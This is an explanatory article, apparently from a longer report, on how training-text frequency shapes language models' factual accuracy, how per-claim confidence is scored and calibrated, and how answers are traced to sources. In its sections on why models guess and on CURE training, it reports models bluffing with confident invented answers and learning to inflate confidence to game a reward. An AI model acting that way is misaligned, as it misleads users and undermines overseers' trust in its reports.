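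Later studies trained small models on Wikipedia alone, which allows more exact counts of how often subjects and answers appear in the training text. The largest LMEnt model correctly answered 7.4% of a set of questions about subjects of varying fame, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together in its training text. The one-billion-weight Olmo 2 model, trained on roughly a thousand times as much text, scored 13.9% and 74%. Earlier work had used Wikipedia page views to estimate how well known a subject was. In the LMEnt tests, the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views or counts of the subject or the answer alone.

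Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, fitted a curve to this relation. They trained eight models with 172 to 432 million weights on English Wikipedia and counted the sentences that named both parts of each fact, such as Uganda and Kampala. They then turned every possible answer into a sentence ("The capital of Uganda is Kampala") and checked which one the model found most probable. If x is the number of sentences, the fitted chance of a correct answer is

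P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

A model with a higher α learns more from each repetition. The table shows the curve's values for the best and worst of the eight models.

| Sentences containing the fact | Best model (α = 0.120) | Worst model (α = 0.084) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 19% | 17% |
| 10 | 34% | 28% |
| 100 | 49% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 51% |

Repetition reduces errors slowly, and halving the best model's error rate takes about 320 times as many matching sentences. The model also gets 12% of facts right when the count found no matching sentence, through lucky guesses, inference from related facts, and sentences that the count missed.

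The curve underestimates accuracy on very common facts. The best model was right on 85% of the facts that appeared about a thousand times or more. All eight models scored between 79% and 89% on these facts, compared with 26% to 33% on the rest. The overall scores imply that only about 3% of the facts in the test were that common, so they had little influence on the fit.

The two studies differ on whether larger models do better on rare facts. Christoph and colleagues found that they did, while model size made little difference on very common facts. In the LMEnt tests, size helped when the subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages and made little difference below that. The form of the questions may explain the difference. A model that has only weakly learned a fact can still pick the right option from a list, but the LMEnt models had to produce the answer themselves. All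 these models are tiny by current standards, so the numbers in the table don't carry over to a model like Claude or GPT, although the general pattern probably does.

### Counting the training text

If repetition predicts accuracy, one way to estimate coverage is to count how often names appear in the training text, without querying the model. Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such counts in *QuCo-RAG* to decide when a model should look something up. They began with Olmo 2, whose pretraining text of roughly four trillion tokens is public. A search index counts a name's appearances in that text within milliseconds.

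The system makes two checks. Before the model answers, the software picks out the names in the question and counts how often each appears in the training text. If the average count is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia and gives the model the results. Then, after each sentence of the answer, a small extra model extracts pairs of names linked by a relation, such as a film and a person linked by "directed by". The software counts the passages of about 1,000 tokens that contain both names. If any pair never appears together, it searches for the first name plus the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

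For one test question, the model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. Without a search, it named the wrong director. The film's title is rare in the training text, so the first check triggered a search, and the model then correctly named Xawery Żuławski. It then gave his mother's name as Anna Żuławski. Those two names never appear together in the training text, so the second check triggered another search, which led to the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

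Across three sizes of Olmo 2 and two sets of multi-step questions, QuCo-RAG beat the best competing method by 5 to 12 percentage points. The largest gain was with the middle-sized model, from 29.7% to 41.7%. Part of the gain must come from how the system words its searches, but one comparison isolates the effect of the counting. With the smallest model on one of the two sets, searching once for every question gave 23.7% correct answers, while searching once only for questions with rare names gave 27.6%, with about a quarter fewer searches.

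The threshold of 1,000 is not a natural boundary between well covered and poorly covered subjects. Min and colleagues raised it as far as ten million, and accuracy hardly changed, largely because the second check makes up for what the first one misses. Averaging the counts for the names in a question is also a doubtful choice for a label. In a question about Anselmo Quintão of Lisbon, the invented engineer from the first section, the city's millions of mentions would hide how rare his name is, which appears only once. Using the rarest name's count instead made little difference to QuCo-RAG's results, again because of the second check, but a label that relied on the first check alone would not have a second check to make up for its misses.

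Counting names is also difficult because one name can refer to several things. "Buffalo" may be a city, an animal or a football team, and QuCo-RAG matches plain strings, which doesn't distinguish between them. LMEnt tested several ways of finding the passages that mention a given thing. When many passages were collected per name, 84% of matches were correct using the exact official name, but only 27% were correct using all known aliases and ignoring capitals. LMEnt's own method, which uses context to work out which Buffalo a passage means, stayed above 97%, but it needs every document to be annotated in advance.

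### Why a count of zero tells you more than a count of fifty

If two names never appear together in four trillion tokens, the model has probably never read a statement connecting them, so a claim that connects them is likely to be invented. If they appear together fifty times, we can conclude much less, because the passages may connect them in a different way than the claim does, or just mention both.

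To measure how much this matters, Min and colleagues took 200 wrong answers from each set of questions and had another model mark the invented sentences. The check for pairs caught 52% of those sentences in one set and 47% in the other. In most of the missed cases, the two names appeared together, but the model had stated the wrong relation between them. When the researchers also required the whole phrase, including the relation, to appear somewhere in the text, the check caught 81% and 77%. This took 39% to 51% more searches because the same relation can be worded in many ways.

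The check would work well on an invented birthday in the Lisbon answer, because Quintão's name and a made-up date would never appear together. It would not help with the minister, because thousands of passages connect Valadouro with the transport ministry.

A count of zero can also be a false alarm. The text may say "NYC" where the model wrote "New York City", and text gathered in 2024 can't confirm anything that happened in 2025. If the only page about Quintão is in Portuguese, it gives his birthday as "9 de março de 1871", and a search for the English date misses it. Min and colleagues accept such false alarms because an unnecessary search does little harm. False alarms do more harm on labels, because readers who keep finding that flagged claims were fine will stop looking at the flags.

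### One open corpus in place of many secret ones

For models whose training text is secret, Min and colleagues used Olmo 2's training text as a substitute. On one set of questions, their method reached 50.0% accuracy with Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 35.9% for the best competing method, and 59.7% with GPT-5-chat, compared with 51.0%.

This works because developers draw on much the same sources, such as Common Crawl, Wikipedia and books. A name that is rare in one large collection of web text is probably rare in the others. The results show only that the counts match well enough to choose when to search. They are likely to match worst where a developer has bought or commissioned text that isn't on the web. A count of zero in Olmo's training text is therefore weaker evidence about a closed model than about Olmo.

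The approach is at least practical, because the index needs no specialised AI chips and can serve any number of models, though it takes up 28 terabytes of disk space.

### Signals inside the model

Developers would not need an index if the model could recognise an unfamiliar subject. Min and colleagues compared QuCo-RAG with methods that search when the model seems unsure. One of these, FLARE, searches when the model gives a low probability to a token it is writing. The table shows the percentage of questions the smallest Olmo 2 model answered correctly, grouped by how often the names in the question appear in the model's training text.

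| Average mentions | Questions | No search | FLARE | QuCo-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 12.8% | 11.1% | 22.8% |
| 1–10 | 117 | 11.1% | 13.7% | 28.2% |
| 11–50 | 119 | 13.4% | 17.6% | 26.9% |
| 51–100 | 66 | 27.3% | 25.8% | 34.8% |
| 101–500 | 198 | 23.2% | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| 501–1,000 | 71 | 29.6% | 33.8% | 39.4% |
| 1,000–5,000 | 141 | 24.1% | 31.2% | 41.8% |
| Over 5,000 | 108 | 25.9% | 27.8% | 42.6% |

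FLARE hardly helped with the rarest names. Min and colleagues conclude that models lack a usable signal of uncertainty about such names. That may be too strong, because FLARE did search, about once per question. In the question about the Polish film, it searched for the wrong director's name, which the model had just made up, so the search could not have led to the right answer. Still, FLARE searched less often for names with no mentions (0.97 times per question) than for those with over 5,000 (1.37), when it should have searched more often for the rarer names.

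The model's hidden states give a clearer signal than token probabilities, which are only its output. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a hidden state into thousands of directions, few of which are active at once. Some directions became active on names of films, cities, songs and athletes that the model could state facts about, and others on names it could state no facts about.

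Strengthening an "unknown" direction made the chat version of the model decline to answer questions about names it knew, and strengthening a "known" direction made it invent facts about names it didn't know. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, before post-training taught it to decline. The model therefore seems to learn to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones in pretraining, and to learn in post-training to use that ability when deciding whether to answer.

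*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model appears to decline to answer by default. A question about a person activates a "can't answer" signal, and a familiar name suppresses it. The model answers basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers artificially switched on the signal for a known answer, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

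The same mechanism can misfire without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The likely explanation is that the model couldn't recall any of his papers, but his name was familiar enough to suppress the default.

The internal signal seems to respond largely to how familiar the name is, which seriously limits its use as a coverage label. In the LMEnt tests, the count for the subject alone predicted accuracy less well than the count for subject and answer together. The signal is most misleading for obscure facts about famous people, where the model has read a great deal about the person but almost nothing about the fact. Both studies concern models from 2024, and newer ones may better distinguish familiarity with a name from knowledge of a particular fact.

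### Scores by subject

Test results can also show roughly which subjects a model knows little about. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 hard questions covering 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without web access and are told that admitting they don't know is better than being wrong. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it.

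When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Scores are far higher in the October 2026 edition, even though it dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

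Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of questions a model got wrong among those it did not get fully right. Together, these figures give a rough estimate of how each model would do on 1,000 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 585 | 45 | 370 |

Fable 5.1 knows more, but Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at recognising what it doesn't know. When Gemini attempts an answer, it is wrong at most about one time in fourteen, compared with about one in four for Fable. Gemini may have been able to answer some of the 370 questions it declined, but a model that declined at random would not get so few wrong. Current models can evidently detect many of their own gaps when they are told that guessing is worse than declining.

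Model rankings also differ by subject, which a single score for each model would not show. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but sixteenth overall.

These results have several weaknesses, though, as a guide to how well a model covers each subject. Artificial Analysis shows the scores by subject as colours, with green for the best model in each subject and red for the worst. The colours show which model to pick for a legal question, but not whether any of them is good enough. If the best score were 10 in law and 60 in software, both would be green. Even the actual scores would not fully establish which subjects are thinly covered, because the makers filtered the questions for difficulty, and a low score in law may mean only that the law questions were harder.

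The map is also coarse. Each topic has about 140 questions on average, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about eight points. Coverage can vary widely within a topic, as it did between household and obscure drugs in the test described earlier. A map by subject would put both kinds of drug in the same zone.

Anthropic (2026) also published a summary of how Claude Sonnet 5.5 did on its 41-subject test. The model gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 and slightly more wrong ones. Its net score was higher than Sonnet 5's but lower than those of the other Claude models tested. The summary helps in choosing between models, but it combines the results for all subjects, so a reader with a question about tax law or geology can't tell how well the model knows either.

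### Languages and regions

The largest blank areas on such a map are outside the English-speaking world. All the original AA-Omniscience questions are in English, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that many of their sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. The current edition belongs to a wider index that is still primarily in English, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Even if a model scores high on that index, its knowledge of Angolan law, for example, remains in the chart's category U (unassessed).

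There are good reasons to expect weaker coverage in these areas. The Olmo 2 text mentions France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil has about three times as many people. In *WorldBench* (2024), Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi asked 20 models for national statistics such as population and unemployment. Errors were about 1.5 times as high for countries in sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones will have fewer errors overall, but the text they are trained on still covers countries unevenly.

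Whether a model can produce a fact may also depend on the language of the question. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built a test for this, *ECLeKTic*, from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages. Models often answered correctly in the article's language but failed when asked the same question in another.

A coverage label would therefore have to reflect the language of the question as well as its subject. The model might give Quintão's birthday when asked in Portuguese but decline or invent a date when asked in English. If the count combined all languages, both answers would get the same grade.

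### Well covered and wrong

Even a perfect measure of coverage would not show whether the text was right. Many pages repeat the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, and many others mention it to refute it. A count of how often "brain" and "10%" appear together includes both. Such counts also treat a news agency report copied by 500 websites as 500 mentions, although there is only one source.

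Frequency can also directly push a model towards wrong answers. Chan and colleagues asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger, and tracked their answers during training. Early on, the models tended to pick the name they had seen more often, which was France, although Brazil is about fifteen times its size. Later they favoured the name in a particular position in the question, and some then learned to compare the areas. The same phases appeared in Olmo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, though not in every task.

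To test whether uneven text causes the first phase, Chan and colleagues trained small models on text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The preference for famous names became much weaker, and the models began comparing correctly earlier in training. With ordinary text, the preference faded but never quite disappeared, and late in training the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more famous name.

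When a model chooses between a famous name and an obscure one, the training text's heavy coverage of the famous name is partly a reason to doubt that answer. A label that rated the answer "France" by how often the training text mentions France would still give it the highest rating.

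## How far can the confidence attached to each claim be trusted?

Heavy coverage in the training data usually makes a claim more likely to be right, but it can also favour a popular mistake. A confidence score should allow for both. Software splits a long answer into claims and scores each one separately. Researchers then test the scores on claims they can check.

### Splitting an answer into claims

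Suppose an assistant writes: "Marta Valadouro is transport minister. She is a lawyer from Porto and took office in 2023." This makes four claims, about her post, her profession, her home town and the year she took office. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) use a small model to rewrite answers as claims of at most 15 words that make sense on their own. "She" becomes "Marta Valadouro", because whoever checks the claim may see only that claim.

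Splitting text into claims can introduce errors, such as dropping a "reportedly", and so can checking the claims. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, warn that these errors distort any test of confidence. By their calculation, if a random 10% of claims are mislabeled, a perfect detector appears to have an AUROC of 0.90 instead of 1.

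### Four sources of a score

The confidence score that takes the least compute is based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words. A common choice is the geometric mean of a claim's token probabilities, which is 1 divided by the perplexity defined earlier.

The claim about the dock engineer's birthday might have ten tokens: eight with a probability of 0.99 each, and two in the date with 0.2 each. The geometric mean is 0.72, even though the model had only about a 4% chance of writing that exact sentence. Multiplying the probabilities gives the 4% figure instead, but it penalises long claims because every extra token lowers the product. Amit and colleagues found that the product was best at ranking right items above wrong ones, but other ways of combining the probabilities were better calibrated.

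Word probabilities contain information about whether an answer is correct. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know More, Know Clearer*, grouped the answers of two small models by the geometric mean of their word probabilities and found that average accuracy rose roughly linearly with it. That holds for groups of answers, and a single answer can still depart far from this trend. A low probability may also mean only that the model had several good ways to word the same fact.

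Another method is to ask the same question several times and score each claim by the share of answers that contain it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai in three attempts, so each date would have scored one third. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets such conflicting answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief. This method works on closed models, but it takes several times as much computation and can't catch an error that the model makes every time. The model in the Lisbon example would probably name Valadouro in ten out of ten attempts.

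Users can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model and takes little compute, but in tests by Amit and colleagues, scores from word probabilities were better than stated numbers at calibration and ranking.

Finally, a separate checker can judge each claim, with or without looking up documents. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on questions about his own life, where he could recognise every error. He also tried language models as judges, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.93 at spotting false statements he had already identified. F1 combines the share of flagged statements that are false with the share of false statements that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. But one man's biography is a narrow test, and a checker without documents may have the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it checks.

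Only a checker with up-to-date documents can detect that a fact has changed since training, which is why the confidence measures in the earlier drift test did little better than guessing.

### Calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers sort claims into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its claims that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

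ECE = (n₁/N) × |a₁ − c₁| + … + (n_m/N) × |a_m − c_m|

Here N is the total number of claims, and bin j contains n_j claims with accuracy a_j and average confidence c_j.

Suppose a model gives 60 claims a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of them are right. It gives another 40 claims 0.6, and 22 of those are right. The accuracies are 0.75 and 0.55, so the gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, and

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11.

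Of the 100 claims, 67 are right. Software could reduce the ECE to zero by labelling every claim 0.67, but the labels would then not distinguish more reliable claims from less reliable ones. It would be better to relabel the claims marked 0.9 as 0.75 and those marked 0.6 as 0.55. The table compares the three sets of labels and includes the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right claim as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower Brier score is better.

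| Labels | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.226 |
| 0.67 for every claim | 0 | 0.50 | 0.221 |
| 0.75 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.212 |

The uninformative label scores better than the original labels on ECE and even slightly better on the Brier score. Only the AUROC shows that it is uninformative. If a study reports only calibration error, its labels may therefore be useless to a reader.

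The repair in the last row, called recalibration, is standard. It requires similar claims with known answers, from which software learns that a confidence of 0.9 from this model means a 0.75 chance of being correct. Recalibration doesn't improve the ranking of claims by confidence, and Amit and colleagues found that the version with bins made the ranking worse because it gives all the claims in a bin the same score.

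### Training a model to score its own claims

In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) used a method they call CURE to train two small models to give a confidence for each claim. The model first reasons about the question and notes what it is unsure of. It then lists its claims with a confidence for each, such as 0.3 for a date it can't confirm. Software can drop claims whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, and the final answer shows the confidence beside each remaining claim.

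The training has three stages. In the first, the model learns the format from example lists whose confidences a larger model has corrected, setting them high where retrieved evidence supports a claim and near zero where it doesn't. Further training then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the reasoning. The second stage teaches calibration by training the model to prefer the corrected list over one with the same claims but different confidences. The third stage rewards accuracy. The model gains 0.4 points for each right claim and loses 0.6 for each wrong one, so including a claim raises its expected score only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being right. This stage leaves the confidence figures out of the reward so that the model can't gain points by changing them.

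The separation matters because training for accuracy and calibration together failed. When Liu and Wang combined both in a single reward, about 95% of the model's confidence figures ended up above 0.9. As training made more of the claims correct, the model could score well by giving them all high confidence. The method also compared whole answers containing different claims, so which answer won depended mostly on the quality of its claims and little on how well its confidence figures matched them.

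The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of questions that call for long answers. L2RF is a competing method that trains for accurate, detailed and relevant answers without confidence figures. The AUROC columns compare the original model, scored by its word probabilities, with the model after CURE.

| Questions | Right claims, L2RF | Right claims, CURE | AUROC, original | AUROC, CURE |
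|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.541 | 0.667 |
| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.591 | 0.669 |
| Biography | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.691 | 0.676 |

The gains in accuracy are large. Accuracy on biographies rose by 18.8 percentage points, a relative improvement of 39.9%, which is the paper's headline figure. The confidence figures improved less. Their AUROC is 0.667, so if one right and one wrong claim are picked at random, the wrong one still has the higher confidence about a third of the time.

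On biographies, the confidence figures got slightly worse, with ECE rising from 0.124 for the original model to 0.189 and AUROC falling a little. Liu and Wang say the original model was well calibrated because it was often wrong and gave uniformly low confidence. That could explain its ECE but not its AUROC of 0.69, which uniform scores can't reach. The same automatic checker supplied the correctness labels in training and marked the final answers, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what that checker accepts.

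### Confidence over the course of a long answer

To avoid the mistakes that automatic checkers make, Amit and colleagues used puzzles whose full answers a program can compute. Their benchmark, SALT, asks models to multiply matrices, predict the output of code, work through logical formulas, translate strands of DNA letter by letter and pick out words of one kind from a passage. The six main tasks contain about 55,000 items, each either right or wrong. The researchers gave them to more than 50 models.

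Raw calibration got much worse over the course of an answer. With average word probabilities as the measure of confidence, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end. The models made more mistakes as they went on, and their word probabilities evidently didn't fall to match. Errors also led to more errors. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, only about half of the later ones were right.

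To test whether the early mistakes caused the later ones, the researchers edited the models' own DNA translations and had the models continue them. Adding errors lowered accuracy on the next letter at least twice as much as correcting errors raised it. Length also had an effect, nearly all of it within the first 67 letters.

These figures may overstate the problem for factual answers. SALT compares each item with the one in the same position in the correct answer, so if a model skips one letter of DNA, most of the letters after it can be marked wrong. In a biography, leaving out a date doesn't make the next sentence false. When Amit and colleagues allowed for such shifts, measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. They kept the strict marking because a right number in the wrong place in a matrix is still an error.

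Recalibration with bins reversed the trend, making the error high at the start of an answer and much lower for most of the rest. This is probably because the software learned one correction for all positions. Early items are more accurate than average, so a correction that suits the whole answer makes their scores too low. A label for long answers might therefore need to account for a claim's position.

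SALT also measured how well scores separate right from wrong items within the same answer. Readers need this separation to decide what to check. For many models, the AUROC for it was between 0.45 and 0.7. Scores for single items were less informative than scores for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, which is a problem for labeling individual claims.

Models trained to reason step by step were more accurate than otherwise identical ones, but their confidence was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The size of this decline is unclear, because the paper's main text gives a 23% drop in AUROC, a measure of that ability, while an appendix gives a typical drop of about 5%. The newest closed models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025.

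### Scoring factual claims without access to the model

Abbasli and colleagues returned to questions about the world in a study from August 2026. Their method needs only a model's text, so it suits closed models. After splitting an answer into claims, it combines two scores for each:

confidence = α × agreement + (1 − α) × verification

Agreement is the share of repeated answers that contain the claim, and α sets its weight. The design allows an outside model or a web search to verify claims, but in the main tests the verification score came from the model that wrote the answer, either as a stated confidence or as word probabilities. The results therefore don't show how well an independent checker would do.

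The table compares these claim scores with a plain confidence score for the whole answer, on the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA.

| Model | ECE, whole answer | ECE, claims | AUROC, whole answer | AUROC, claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.006 | 0.765 | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.594 | 0.618 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.310 | 0.126 | 0.547 | 0.621 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.044 | 0.123 | 0.621 | 0.619 |
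| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.200 | 0.532 | 0.549 |

GPT-4o's nearly perfect calibration came from agreement alone, since α was 1. Its AUROC was also much lower, so the claim scores were less useful for deciding which answers to trust. Calibration got worse for three of the five models. Trivia answers are short and contain few claims to split, so the method might do better on long answers.

GPT-4o had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.412 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that the model confidently states falsehoods and that its confidence scores reflect the same mistake, but another of their results makes this doubtful. GPT-4o's error rate, averaged over every possible threshold for keeping or dropping answers, was 0.002. Given the poor ranking they report, the average could be that low only if the grading marked almost every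 answer as right. An ECE of 0.412 would then mean that the scores were much too low.

Their practical advice still makes sense. A model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it in every sample, so the samples will largely agree, and only evidence from outside the model can reveal the error.

### Words such as "probably"

Assistants mostly express confidence in words. To find out what "probably" means from a given model, someone has to collect the claims it marks that way and count how many are right. If 80 out of 100 are, the word means 80% for that model on those subjects. Another check is to compare the model's wording with its measured uncertainty, such as how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question ten times. A model that says "probably" about a name it gives all ten times is understating its confidence, and one that gives a different date each time without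 hedging is overstating it.

Some real answers fail this comparison. DeepSeek-V3 gave its three birthdays for Kalai without a hedge. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues also asked three assistants what "PGGB" stands for. DeepSeek began its wrong answer with "Of course!". ChatGPT replied that the letters can mean different things depending on context, then gave an invented phrase as one of the most common meanings. Its caveat expresses doubt only about which meaning the user wants, not about whether the meaning it gave exists.

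Larger tests of expressed confidence are hardly more encouraging. Abbasli and colleagues had models rate how decisive they were on a 14-level scale, which software converted to numbers. When the models reasoned before answering the trivia questions, the ECE was 0.047 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.144 for GPT-4 and 0.310 for GPT-4o. The AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.56 for all three, so even DeepSeek-R1's well-calibrated ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, much like the label of 0.67 for every claim.

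When a model writes "probably" unprompted, the word may differ in reliability from a confidence rating given on request. It is unlikely to be much more exact, because post-training rewards a tone that people like, which can be cautious or assured regardless of the facts. The wording can also be too cautious. For example, GPT-5 said it did not know values that it then picked correctly 61% of the time.

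### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models bluff because bluffing raises their scores on the usual tests. Suppose a test counts only right answers, and two models each know the answers to 60 of its 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that says "I don't know" to the other 40 scores 60. The model that guesses scores about 64 but gives about 36 wrong answers. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, so models become more likely to guess.

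Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. But o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. They also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

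They also tested whether accuracy scores discourage a fix. Each model answered SimpleQA questions twice and judged whether its two answers to each question agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the fix | Wrong with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
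| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5's share of right answers fell by seven percentage points, while its share of wrong answers fell by thirty. Most people would accept that tradeoff, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it for all four models.

### Changing the scoring

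The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L and abstaining earns 0, a model with a probability p of being right can expect p − L(1 − p) from answering. This is positive only if

p > L / (1 + L).

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, answering is worthwhile when confidence is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. A model that is given the penalty can therefore answer quiz questions even when its confidence is low, but decline a medical question unless its confidence is high.

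When the researchers stated the rules this way, the fix improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where they adapted it to choose the better of two answers. The four models also abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the fix, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of attempted answers were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. This is direct evidence that leading models of late 2025 were overconfident.

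Penalties teach a model when to answer, but a quality label needs the probability itself. The Brier score can reward that. If a claim has a true chance q of being right and the model states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q, so the honest figure gives the best result. This guarantee wasn't enough in the CURE experiments, where Liu and Wang built their failed joint reward from this score and the model still learned to be confident about nearly everything.

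*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) supports the argument, reporting that moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *I-CALM* (2026) encourages abstention without changing the model's weights. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns that training with penalties can collapse, plausibly because a model that always abstains gets the same reward every time and so has nothing left to learn from.

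Another objection is that models may invent answers mainly because they can't tell when they don't know, rather than because they were rewarded for guessing. If so, new scoring rules will achieve less than Kalai and colleagues hope. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them by experiment. Its design compares questions about real but obscure papers with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply differs, so the comparison can show how much the reward for guessing matters.

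Kalai and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that users rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be. A model that abstains well when told the penalty for a wrong answer may still guess in ordinary conversation.

Results from 2026 suggest that the incentive is strong but developers can resist it. Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5 set a record in April with 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, the knowledge test described earlier. It answered nearly nine in ten of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining. The article calls this inevitable, but six months later, on the newer edition of the test, Gemini 4 Carbon gave far fewer wrong answers at a similar accuracy.

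## Can a claim be traced to its source?

Readers have to trust the software that computed a confidence score, but if they have a source, they can check the claim themselves. For a language model, tracing a claim to its source can mean finding the training document the model learned it from, or checking whether the page the model cites supports it.

Suppose the assistant in the Lisbon example has web search switched on, gives Anselmo Quintão's birthday and cites a museum's page. It may have learned the date from the local history website in training and found the museum's page later. In that case, the page is good evidence if it gives the same date, but the model didn't get the date there. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* mentions this as a general weakness of retrieval, since nothing guarantees that a model bases its answer on the documents it has fetched.

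### Matching an answer to the training text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's entire training data for word-for-word matches with its answer. The Allen Institute for AI offers the tool for its Olmo models. For the largest Olmo 2 model, the training data totals 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training examples.

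The tool finds every stretch of the answer that appears verbatim in the training data, and extends each match as far as it goes within a sentence. Most matches are ordinary phrases such as "one of the most". To remove them, the tool multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which are long or contain rare words. It keeps one for every 20 tokens of the answer, or 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. It then fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how well their words match the question and answer.

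Reading trillions of tokens for each answer would take far too long, so the developers sort the training text in advance. They list every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it. The longest match for any passage is then next to where the passage itself would go in the list. A search takes about 4.5 seconds.

In one example, an Olmo model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool found the phrase in the training data and showed the documents containing it. For most pretraining documents, it also gives the address of the original web page, so a reader can judge the source.

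Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as the cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it. The model may have learned the fact from hundreds of pages that word it differently, and the tool would find none of them. A page with the exact words may have had no lasting effect, because models forget much of their training data. The words may also come from a sentence that rejects the claim, as on pages that refute the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. When a language model rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, the top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50, so many matches were only loosely related to the answer.

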